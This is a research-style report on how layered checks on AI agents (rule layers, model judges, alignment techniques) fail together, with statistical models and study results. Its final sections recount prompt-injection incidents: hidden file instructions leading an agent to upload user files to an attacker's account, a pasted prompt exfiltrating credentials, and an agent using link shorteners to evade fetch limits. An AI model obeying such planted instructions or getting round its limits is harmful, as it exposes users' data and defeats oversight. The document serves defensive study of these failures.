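Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that joint failures should be expected even if the teams have no influence on each other at all. Their argument concerns programs, but it applies equally to checks on an agent's actions:

1. Take one harmful action, *x*. Let *t*(*x*) be the probability that a check misses it, if we pick the check at random from all those that developers might have built.
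2. Pick two checks separately. For this particular action, their errors are independent, so the probability that both miss it is *t*(*x*)².
3. Now let the action vary too. The probability that both checks miss a randomly chosen harmful action is the average of *t*(*x*)² over all such actions.

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both miss) = E[*t*²] = E[*t*]² + Var(*t*).

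The first term, E[*t*]², is the probability that both checks miss a harmful action if their misses are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every harmful action is equally hard to catch. Since some actions are almost always harder to catch than others, two checks built in this way will miss the same ones more often than they would if their misses were independent.

Suppose that 90% of the harmful actions reaching the office assistant's gate are easy to recognise, such as an email that sends a password to a stranger, and that a check misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, such as payment of a forged invoice from a real supplier, and a check misses 55% of them. A single check then misses

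0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 6.4%

of all harmful actions. If two checks were independent, they would both miss 0.064², or about 0.4%. The true figure is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.0%,

which is more than seven times as high.

An action that the first check misses is more likely to be a hard one, which the second check is also more likely to miss. Before either check runs, the action has a 10% chance of being hard. After the first check misses it, that chance rises to 86%, and the second check's chance of missing it rises from 6.4% to 47%.

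More checks of the same kind help surprisingly little:

| Number of checks | Missed by all of them | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 0.41% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.026% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.0001% |

In this example, five checks together miss more than independence predicts for two.

Assuming independence can cause a much larger error when the checks are very good. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A single program fails 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. They fail together 0.37% of the time, about a hundred times more often, because nearly all the failures occur on a few difficult inputs where both programs often fail.

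The model explains why checks fail together but is little help in predicting these failures. To estimate *t*(*x*) for a particular action, someone would have to build many separate checks and see how many missed it. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that developers can't assume any particular degree of dependence between two versions and have to measure it.

### Checks with different weaknesses

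Eckhardt and Lee assume that both checks come from the same development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to two different processes, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The result becomes

P(both miss) = E[*t*_A] × E[*t*_B] + Cov(*t*_A, *t*_B).

The variance is now a covariance, which can be negative. It is negative when the actions that are hard for one kind of check tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the two checks failed independently.

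To see how much this could matter, suppose that each kind of check still misses 55% of its own hard actions and 1% of the rest, but that the two kinds find different actions hard:

| Share of A's hard actions that are also hard for B | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| All | 3.0% |
| Half | 1.6% |
| One tenth | 0.41% |
| None | 0.12% |

Each check misses 6.4% on its own in every row. The third row matches the prediction for independent checks, so very few actions in that row can be hard for both.

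This is the formal reason to pair a judge with a fixed rule rather than with a second judge. A persuasive email that fools two judges has no effect on a spending cap, though the forged invoice can be hard for both a cap and a judge to catch. Yang's study is one attempt to measure how often agent actions are hard for both kinds of check.

The difference matters even more if an attacker chooses the actions. In the first row of the table, an attacker who uses only hard actions gets past both checks 30% of the time (0.55²). In the last row, any action that is hard for one check is easy for the other, so the same attacker succeeds 0.55% of the time.

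A less accurate check can therefore be the better one to add. A check of the original kind misses 6.4% of harmful actions on its own, and adding a second of the same kind would reduce that to 3.0%. Adding a check that misses 20% of harmful actions, but with the same probability for every action, would reduce it to 1.3%. However, a check that misses nearly everything adds almost nothing, however different it is. Littlewood and colleagues also doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real system without measuring it.

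Negative dependence does occur, though. In two programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system, researchers found some pairs of individual faults that coincided far less often than chance would predict. Bishop explains that in these pairs, one program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so whenever one was wrong, the other was right.

An experiment on railway signalling shows what pairing unlike methods can achieve with people. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, analysed results from 63 computer science students who looked for errors in two simulated signalling programs. Each program contained eight planted faults. Of the students, 27 read the code and 36 ran tests on it. From the share of students who missed each fault, the researchers calculated how many faults different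 pairs would miss:

| Pair | Faults missed, program 1 | Faults missed, program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

On the second program, the mixed pair did better than it would have if the two methods had failed independently. Testers missed one fault 94% of the time, but code readers missed it only 15% of the time. Several other faults showed a similar gap in one direction or the other. On the first program, the covariance between the two methods' failures was slightly positive, but the mixed pair still beat both matched pairs. So two different kinds of check can be worth combining even if their failures are positively correlated.

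The evidence is limited because each program had only eight faults and the differences from independence were small. The researchers also calculated the joint figures instead of observing pairs at work. They assumed that for any given fault, one person's success had no bearing on another's.

Antivirus software is closer to an action gate, because its opponents try to escape detection. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) examined how much detection might improve if a system used several products. According to *Diversity for Security*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers collected 1,599 malware samples over 178 days from honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attacks. They submitted the samples to the detection engines of 32 products, and the results suggested that combining products could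 bring significant gains. In a later study with a much larger dataset, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, the same group says that security guidance often prescribes diverse defences, though evidence that they work is rare.

These antivirus products compare files with signatures of known malware, so they are more like a blocklist than an AI judge. Their results on malware found in the wild, like results on any fixed set of tests, are also only weak evidence of how they would do against an attacker who keeps modifying a file until none of them flags it.

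### Language models that make the same mistakes

An owner who distrusts a single judge might add a second one from a different company. The second judge helps less the more similar the two models' mistakes are. How often the models agree is a misleading measure of that similarity, because accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make mistakes independently would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%.

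One established measure, *error consistency*, corrects for this:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models in this example matched on 91% of questions, *k* would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the models match as often as independent ones would, and 1 means that they get exactly the same questions wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, so two models that are almost evenly split between the same options count as similar even if their top choices differ.

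They then tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult exam questions, once as multiple choice and once as open questions. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine judges marked the open answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it more, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because the judges also tended to resemble the more accurate models. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly (51% against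 41%).

Goel and colleagues compare this to human interviewers preferring candidates like themselves. But shared errors could explain it without favouritism. A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it learned in training, so if it and the other model learned the same falsehood, it will mark the false answer as correct. Under either explanation, a judge used as an action gate would be most likely to approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

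Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. More capable models make fewer mistakes, though, so pairs of them aren't necessarily less safe. Two independent judges that each miss 10% of harmful actions will both miss 1% of them. Two better judges that each miss only 2% will have the same joint miss rate if each misses half of the harmful actions that the other misses. But an owner who assumed that the better judges were independent would expect a joint miss rate of 0.04%, a twenty-fifth of the actual rate.

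The study's nine judges were Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral models that are now well out of date, and they marked exam answers rather than deciding whether an action was authorised. The study is therefore better evidence that similarity can bias a judge than of how large the bias would be in a current model that approves or blocks an agent's actions.

### When the judge resembles the agent

The same reasoning applies to an agent and its judge. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, considers software that one AI model writes and another checks. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the writer makes a certain kind of error on task *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses it. An error then gets through with probability

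E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

If an agent and its judge use models from the same family, the covariance between their failures is likely to be positive, because a model that tends to make an error may also tend to miss it when judging. For example, both could misread the user's request in the same way.

Developers often test a judge on harmful actions they wrote themselves, but these may be easier for the judge to catch than the agent's own mistakes. Ghanem proposes dividing the judge's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 would indicate that the judge's errors are independent of the agent's, and a higher ratio would show that tests with planted errors understate how often the judge misses the agent's own.

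Buying the judge from another company removes only some of the overlap. The two companies probably train their models' behaviour differently, but their models learn from much of the same text. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models, which found security vulnerabilities in at least 62% of the programs. The models produced vulnerable code at only slightly different rates and made broadly the same coding errors.

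Ghanem recommends adding checks that work differently, such as program analysers and formal proofs, because they don't share a model's blind spots for the errors they cover. But a proof that a program satisfies its specification won't reveal that the specification itself is wrong. A human reviewer can also provide an independent check, unless they read the model's verdict first. Escalation carries this risk when the prompt includes the judge's reasons, which may lead the reviewer to repeat the judge's mistake.

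Ghanem presents all this as a hypothesis to test. There is evidence that pairs of models share errors, but no one has yet measured joint failures across models that write, defend and attack the same software.

### Failure conditions that alignment techniques share

Developers also rely on several layers when they train models to behave safely. Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether those layers would fail together.

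They examined seven techniques and asked whether each would be likely to fail under seven conditions:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for example by accepting a less capable system.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its capabilities advance in sudden jumps.
- Models begin early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
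- Evaluating a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- A model learns to behave well in training but applies what it learned in dangerous ways elsewhere.

Their ratings add up as follows:

| Technique | Basic idea | Conditions under which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Reward answers that people rate highly | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Reward answers that a model rates highly, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
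| Weak-to-strong generalization | Train a strong model under a weaker supervisor | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Have two AIs argue before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | Have a person split hard tasks among weaker AIs, then train on the results | 2 | 0 |

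Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization fit easily into current training methods, but they share almost all their failure conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six, and human feedback has all but one of these, because it gives AI systems no opportunity to collude. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than three independent layers would provide.

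Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In their analysis, debate can expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering may not, while representation engineering withstands most of the conditions that threaten debate. Only dangerous generalization threatens both, and it also threatens every other technique they consider except Scientist AI. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses, but both are so expensive that companies may not use them. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that it can be combined with representation engineering in practice.

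Dung and Mai based all of these ratings on reasoning about how the techniques work and ran no experiments. They call the analysis exploratory and expect to revise it. Some of the ratings are debatable even by their own account. For example, they rate iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but say in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, a shared condition identifies a case that may be hard for both techniques, but it also doesn't measure the correlation between their failures. The joint failure rate depends on how often the case arises and how often each technique fails when it does. If two techniques each failed independently half the time under a condition with a 1% chance of arising, the condition would add about 0.25 percentage points to their joint failure rate. At a 40% chance, it would add 10 points, but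 the table of ratings would be the same.

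## Do the errors of rules and judges coincide on agent actions?

Yang's October 2026 study is the most direct test so far of whether rules and judges miss the same actions. The rule layer missed 13.4% of harmful actions, and one judge, Claude Opus, missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, the rate mentioned earlier. They both missed 7 of the 560 harmful actions, or 1.3%.

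Another judge, Claude Haiku, also missed 10.5% of harmful actions. If its errors were independent of Opus's, the two would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time (29 of 560). Replacing the rule layer with Haiku would therefore make that layer slightly more accurate by itself, but the combined system would let through four times as many harmful actions.

### The actions and the checks

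The 1,119 actions are test cases that people or models wrote, not recordings of agents at work. They come from three collections built for AgentTrust, Yang's own system for checking agents' tool calls:

| Collection | Actions | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful actions the rules missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to tune the rules | 300 | 129 | 133 | 6.2% |
| Written later by the project team | 630 | 344 | 188 | 6.1% |
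| Mostly cloud and database work | 189 | 87 | 58 | 52.9% |

The remaining 180 actions deserved only a warning, and Yang left them out of the error rates. Whenever a case in the second collection exposed a gap in the rules, the team added a rule and kept the case, so this collection is not a fully independent test of the rules. A language model wrote the third collection. An outside annotator relabelled its cases without seeing the original labels, and the project kept only the cases where the two labels agreed, so the collection contains few borderline cases.

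The rule layer consists of 174 regular expressions, which are patterns that code matches against the text of an action. It has no spending caps or sandboxes. The four judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). They saw the proposed action and its parameters but not the user's request or the agent's earlier steps. The test therefore does not cover mistakes about what the user had agreed to, which caused most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined.

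Every check could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review" (an escalation). An escalation counts as a catch in Yang's *primary* count and as a failure to stop the action in the *strict* count. The percentages so far use the primary count.

### How many layers a stack is worth

Yang compares stacks whose checks have different miss rates by calculating how many independent layers would produce the same joint miss rate. Two checks count as two layers if their errors are independent, and as one if they miss exactly the same actions.

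In general, let *P* be the joint miss rate of *k* checks, and let *g* be the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The number of *multiplication-equivalent layers* is

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*, where *g* = (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₖ)^(1/*k*).

For the rules and Opus, *g* is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, which gives

*n* = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.06.

For Haiku and Opus, *g* is 0.1054, and

*n* = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 ≈ 1.32.

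A value slightly above 2 means that two checks missed the same actions a little less often than independent checks would. With only seven joint misses, the excess over 2 could easily be due to chance.

The measure also has a floor of ln(smallest *p*) / ln *g*, because the joint miss rate can't exceed that of the best check. The floor equals 1 when all the checks have the same miss rate and rises as their rates diverge. For example, a check that misses 1% and one that misses 50% score at least 1.74 together, even if the weaker one adds nothing. The floors in the two examples above are 1.06 for the rules with Opus and 1.00 for Haiku with Opus, so unequal miss rates don't explain either result.

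Under the strict count, the rules missed 78 of the 560 harmful actions, GPT-5.5 missed 55, Haiku 76, Opus 61 and Sonnet 107. The pairs compare as follows:

| Pair | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, observed | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 7.7 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Rules and Haiku | 10.6 | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 8.5 | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
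| Rules and Sonnet | 14.9 | 14 | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 7.5 | 31 | 1.34 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6.0 | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 10.5 | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8.3 | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 14.5 | 52 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 11.7 | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |

A rule layer and a judge are thus equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1 layers, and two judges to about 1.2 to 1.4. Ordinary correlations between two checks' misses show the same split, with a median of 0.014 for the four pairs that include the rules and 0.430 for the six pairs of judges. Only the six correlations between judges were statistically significant.

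The gap widens in larger stacks. If the four judges' errors were independent, all four would miss the same harmful action about once in 3,600. They jointly missed 19 of the 560 harmful actions, or about one in 29, which makes the four judges together as effective as 1.65 independent layers. Adding the rules reduced the joint misses from 19 to two.

### Judges from different companies

Judges from competing companies overlapped slightly less than judges from the same company. The three pairs that combine GPT-5.5 with a Claude model scored 1.34 to 1.44 layers, against 1.22 to 1.32 for the three pairs of Claude models. But this small gain may have come from how GPT-5.5's verdicts were collected. They came from an older collection in which it judged 90 actions at a time, with no record of the model version or settings.

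Yang therefore added a DeepSeek model as a fifth judge and recorded which version answered each request. DeepSeek judged two of the three collections, containing 431 harmful actions. Paired with each of the other four judges, it was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude models. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 were worth only 1.26 layers together, even though they come from different companies and neither company was involved in the other model's verdicts. DeepSeek and the rules were worth 1.83 layers. These results agree with earlier evidence that models from different companies share many of their errors.

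*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) includes a small test of whether a judge works less well when it runs on the same model as the agent. Gemma-4-31B first acted as both the agent and its checker. When the researchers replaced the checker with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate of high-severity errors fell by 2.1 percentage points, but the true effect could be anything from a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 5.9. With one run of 48 scenarios, the test can't rule out a substantial problem with using the same model for both roles. The study gives clearer evidence that adding rules and a model checker reduces high-severity errors compared with permissions alone. The reduction was 5.0 to 7.3 points, depending on which agent the researchers left out of the analysis.

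### Independent but not always useful

A check can fail independently of a judge and still catch very little. On the cloud collection, the rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, mainly because they weren't written for that kind of work. Even if those misses were independent of a judge's, the rules would let through about half of the harmful actions the judge missed.

The number of equivalent layers hides this problem. On the cloud actions, the rules paired with a judge scored a high 1.75 to 2.05, but the floors were already 1.54 to 1.73 because the rules were much less accurate than the judges. With only 87 harmful actions, the test couldn't show that these pairs overlapped less than pairs of judges did.

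A rule and a judge made a better stack than two judges in all 12 comparisons on the project team's 630 actions under the strict count, but in only one comparison on the cloud actions. Yang had planned to conclude that a rule and a judge are better in general, but withdrew that claim.

Another test compared what an owner would gain by adding the rules or a fourth judge to a panel of three judges. Under the strict count, the three Claude judges all missed the same 32 harmful actions. The rules caught 28 of these, while GPT-5.5, as the fourth judge, blocked 13. On the three panels that included GPT-5.5, the rules caught 17 to 22 of the joint misses, and the fourth judge caught zero to six.

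Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud systems. It cut the rule layer's strict miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. On the cloud collection, all four judges had already caught every harmful action that the pack newly blocked. The better rules would therefore have helped an owner with no judge a great deal, but not one who already had three.

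The pack also made the rules look less independent. On the cloud actions, the rules' scores with each judge fell from 1.75–2.05 to 1.56–1.88, although the number of joint misses didn't change. The rules missed fewer actions overall, so the misses they shared with the judges made up a larger proportion. A stack's score can therefore fall without the stack getting worse.

The blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions, but it still caught two or three of the joint misses on every panel, far fewer than the main rules caught but more than the cloud pack added. A check's accuracy when tested alone is evidently a poor guide to its value alongside other checks. The cloud pack's result suggests that rule writers should start from the actions the judges missed rather than those the old rules missed. However, it rests on fewer than 20 newly caught actions, so it doesn't show that improving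 rules is generally a waste of effort.

An extra check also adds false blocks. Yang's earlier report, *AgentTrust* (2026), tested the rules with a judge that reviewed every action they hadn't blocked. Misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, but false blocks rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. Many of the judge's extra objections were reasonable given the information it had, which didn't include the project's policies or whether a command would run on a live system.

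### Five conclusions that depend on escalations

GPT-5.5 is the judge described earlier that escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions. The other judges escalated between 2 and 17, and the rules three. Yang found that the choice between the two counts changed five conclusions, always in a way that made GPT-5.5 look better when escalations counted as catches:

| Question | Escalation counts as caught | Escalation counts as not stopped |
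|---|---|---|
| How often does GPT-5.5 miss a harmful action? | 1.4%, far better than any other judge | 9.8%, similar to the others |
| How strongly do its misses correlate with other judges' misses? | 0.15 to 0.25, the weakest of any judge | At least 0.33, like the others |
| How many harmful actions does it catch that the three Claude judges all miss? | 21 | 13 |
| How many layers is it worth with one Claude judge? | 1.40 to 1.57, well above most Claude pairs | 1.34 to 1.44, slightly above them |
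| In how many comparisons does a rule and a judge clearly beat two judges? | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are closer to changes in size. In the first and clearest, the most accurate judge becomes an ordinary one. The third also matters to anyone choosing what to buy. Under the primary count, the three Claude judges jointly missed 26 actions. The rules caught 22 of these and GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21, but eight of those 21 were escalations. If nobody is there to answer them, the rules are a much better addition than GPT-5.5.

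Yang had no human reviewers to test, but their effect is easy to calculate. If they refuse a share *q* of the escalated actions, GPT-5.5's effective miss rate is

(8 + 47 × (1 − *q*)) / 560.

Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If reviewers refused escalated harmful actions at that rate, GPT-5.5 would miss 8.7% of harmful actions, close to the strict figure. If they refused 90%, the miss rate would fall to 2.3%. People may pay more attention to rare escalations than the testers paid to routine prompts, but an owner would have to check this before using the primary count.

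### How firm the result is

The lack of a detected correlation between rules and judges does not establish that they are independent. Yang tried to show that a judge's miss changed the odds of a rule miss by less than a factor of two in either direction. The test did not show this for any of the four pairs, mostly because there were too few joint misses for a precise estimate. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the primary count was compatible with effects ranging from a threefold decrease in the odds to a tenfold increase.

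To pass a second test, a pair only needed a correlation below 0.30. All four pairs that included the rules passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses clearly overlap. Yang had decided beforehand that a result like this would disqualify the test.

The difference between pairing rules with a judge and pairing two judges is better supported. When Yang resampled the pooled data to estimate uncertainty, the strict scores ranged from 1.67 to 2.53 for rules with a judge and from 1.16 to 1.55 for two judges. Within each collection, the pairs with the rules still scored higher, but the ranges overlapped, so no single collection would have been enough to establish the difference.

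It is also uncertain why the judges' misses overlap. Some of the overlap comes from the differences in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described. To estimate how much, Yang rated each action's difficulty by how many of the remaining checks missed it, then compared the judges on actions of similar difficulty. Difficulty explained between 31.8% and 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which checks set the rating and how Yang counted escalations.

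The rest could come from weaknesses that the judges share, or from kinds of difficulty that the rating doesn't capture. Yang looked for one possible shared weakness, disguised commands, but two judges both missed these less often than they both missed other harmful actions. The cause matters to an owner mainly when choosing a third judge, because a differently trained model might avoid a shared weakness but would probably struggle with the same hard cases.

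The rule layer Yang tested also came from the same project as the test cases. Patching the rules in response to the second collection had little effect on the result. Scores on that collection were 1.67 to 1.74 with the unpatched rules and 1.66 to 1.82 with the patched ones.

A collection from another team gave a weaker result. Yang ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 pieces of risky code from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec. Every check missed most of them. The rules missed 431 and the judges between 336 and 407. To allow for the different floors, Yang placed each score on a scale from 0 (as much overlap as possible) to 1 (independence):

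| Data, strict count | Rules with a judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust collections | 0.86 to 1.10 | 0.08 to 0.33 |
| RedCode-Exec | 0.43 to 0.49 | 0.11 to 0.19 |

The errors of rules and judges still overlapped less than those of two judges, but they were only about halfway to independence. Much of the overlap disappeared when Yang compared actions of similar difficulty, but that doesn't help an owner, who has to deal with the hard actions too. Anyone who assumed independence based on the AgentTrust results would have badly overestimated how well the stack worked on this code.

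The judges' miss rates were unstable. When Yang requested verdicts from Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the substitution was a field in the record that named the model. The substitution affected 79% of the harmful cloud actions and 32% of those in the tuning collection, so it could have distorted any comparison between the two sets.

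Yang therefore repeated the test with fixed versions of all three Claude models. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 harmful actions under the primary count, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5 in the main test, but it objected to 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with Sonnet 5's four. The scores hardly changed, at 1.88 to 2.18 for rules with a judge and 1.20 to 1.37 for two judges. The pattern of overlap seems more stable than any judge's miss rate, which an owner would need to remeasure after each change of model.

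Yang tested only pattern-matching rules, which read the same text as the judges. Other hard limits an owner might choose, such as a spending cap or a sandbox, don't depend on wording, so their misses might overlap less with a judge's, but the study's data can't show whether they do. For the office assistant, the overlap would depend on how many convincing forgeries fall below the cap.

The other gap is that nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the patterns can avoid them and then look for wording that a judge will accept. The seven actions that both the rules and Opus missed are a small share of the test set, but an attacker could concentrate on actions like those. Yang warns owners facing such an attacker not to treat a score near 2 as protection.

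### Rules and judges in a clinic and a support desk

Two other studies tested rules and judges on the same errors, with opposite results. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) planted one error in each of 416 records of agents working with medical records. A rule-based checker caught 71% of the errors, and a majority vote of six judges caught 87%. Together they missed about 3%, slightly less than the 3.8% expected if their misses were independent.

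The checker and the judges had very different weaknesses:

| Planted error | Records | Caught by the checker | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong medical code | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
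| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |

In every row but the last, either the checker or the majority of judges caught all the errors. The errors that both missed must therefore all have been misreported values, such as a lab result that differs from the one in the patient's record. An owner could use a table like this, but not the overall figure of 97%, to decide what to fix next.

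Adding more judges helped much less than adding the checker. Ghafouri scored each judge by the share of faulty records it flagged minus the share of correct ones it flagged. The best judge scored 0.81 and all six together scored only about 0.85, because "their errors largely overlap". The checker had an advantage over Yang's patterns, since it could compare each step with the patient's full record. All the correct records in Ghafouri's test had already passed the checker, so the study can't show how often the checker would block correct records.

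In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) found much more overlap after planting 300 errors, 50 each of six kinds, in the records of a simulated customer-support agent. Eight rules together caught every error of four kinds and none of the other two, so they missed a third of the errors. A judge with 14 billion parameters, told to check every step, missed 43 errors, or 14.3%. If the misses were independent, the rules and the judge would both miss about 4.8% of the errors, but they both missed 41, or 13.7%.

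On Yang's measure, this pair counts as 1.31 layers, barely above its floor of 1.28. The rules added almost nothing to the judge, even though the two worked in completely different ways. All 41 joint misses were promises the agent invented in its reply to the customer. None of the eight rules checked the reply. The judge read it but rarely compared it with the record, and in 11 of the 41 misses it mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it.

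Running the same judge three times and taking a majority vote tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases all three runs had missed the promise. The exact figures depend on a small model and only four invented sentences, one of which the judge caught every time. But any combination of rules and judges could miss the same error. If the office assistant's rules check only recipients and amounts, and its judge mainly checks whether each step was authorised, an email that falsely promises early payment to a supplier could get past both.

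### Correlations in a seven-layer stack

The closest predecessor to Yang's study is *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, in which Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) tested seven layers meant to prevent a chatbot from giving harmful answers. Their test, unlike Yang's, adapted to the defences. They could measure the correlation between failures for 15 pairs of layers, and all 15 correlations were positive, from 0.30 to 0.75. The joint failure rate exceeded the product of the separate rates by up to 17.2 percentage points.

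Yang's judges correlate with one another at 0.33 to 0.60 under the strict count, which is within that range. The rules and the judges correlate at −0.03 to 0.05, far below it. One possible reason is that all seven layers protected the same model, whereas Yang's rules and judges examined actions without relying on a shared model. None of the seven layers was a set of handwritten rules like Yang's.

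In a later version of the study, Alotaibi and colleagues reported that the 0.30 to 0.75 range may be inflated, because their first method could make two layers' tests repeat each other. With separate tests, the correlations among the 15 pairs that exclude the strongest layer were 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs against the model with no defences also had a correlation of 0.62. Some requests were easier to get past the model than others, and this explained 71% to 83% of the association between layers. The layers were still far from independent, but the researchers could no longer attribute this to particular combinations of layers.

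Both versions also tested whole stacks, and the layers' separate failures did not accurately predict the results in either. With the strongest layer removed, the prediction in the first version was that 19% of harmful requests would succeed against the other six, but none did. In the later version, the prediction was 47%, and 57% succeeded. False refusals were also hard to predict. When the seven layers in the later version were tested separately, 60% of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the complete stack refused 83%. Some layers change the next layer's input, so together they can cause refusals that none of them would cause alone.

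## How limits and judges have failed together in deployed systems

Test sets can measure how often two checks miss the same actions, but incidents in real systems better show why. Four shared causes stand out in the incidents that AI companies have described since 2025: a permission that was broader than intended, a source of instructions that every layer trusted, a check that ran too late, and a barrier that nobody had tested. In some of these cases, developers had switched the judge off, so one mistake in a hard limit was enough to cause the failure.

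### An approved address that allowed too much

Claude Cowork's virtual machine can send data only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside party reported a case in which a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy, a program that checks outgoing traffic, allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was approved.

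The allowlist should have kept the files from leaving, but it failed even though it worked exactly as written. Its designers had thought of it as a list of safe destinations. But the approved address accepted uploads to anyone's account, so permission to contact it also allowed files to be sent to a stranger. This incident led Anthropic to treat an allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

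Anthropic adds that its model-based defences had nothing unusual to catch. That may be slightly too strong, since the instructions came from a file, and a judge that compared the upload with the user's request might have flagged it. But a judge that considered only the destination would have allowed the upload, as the proxy did.

To close the gap, Anthropic added a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy forwards a request to Anthropic's service only if the request carries the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to run there because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

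The office assistant's owner could easily create a similar gap by approving a cloud storage service's address so the assistant can file invoices. The same address might also let the assistant upload to other people's accounts, create public links or invite outsiders into a folder. A safer limit would allow only uploads to the owner's account.

An agent can find such gaps without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A shortened link hides its destination, so a rule that checks only the address has little information to use.

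### An instruction from a trusted user

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request for help, and the prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. When Anthropic tried the same prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

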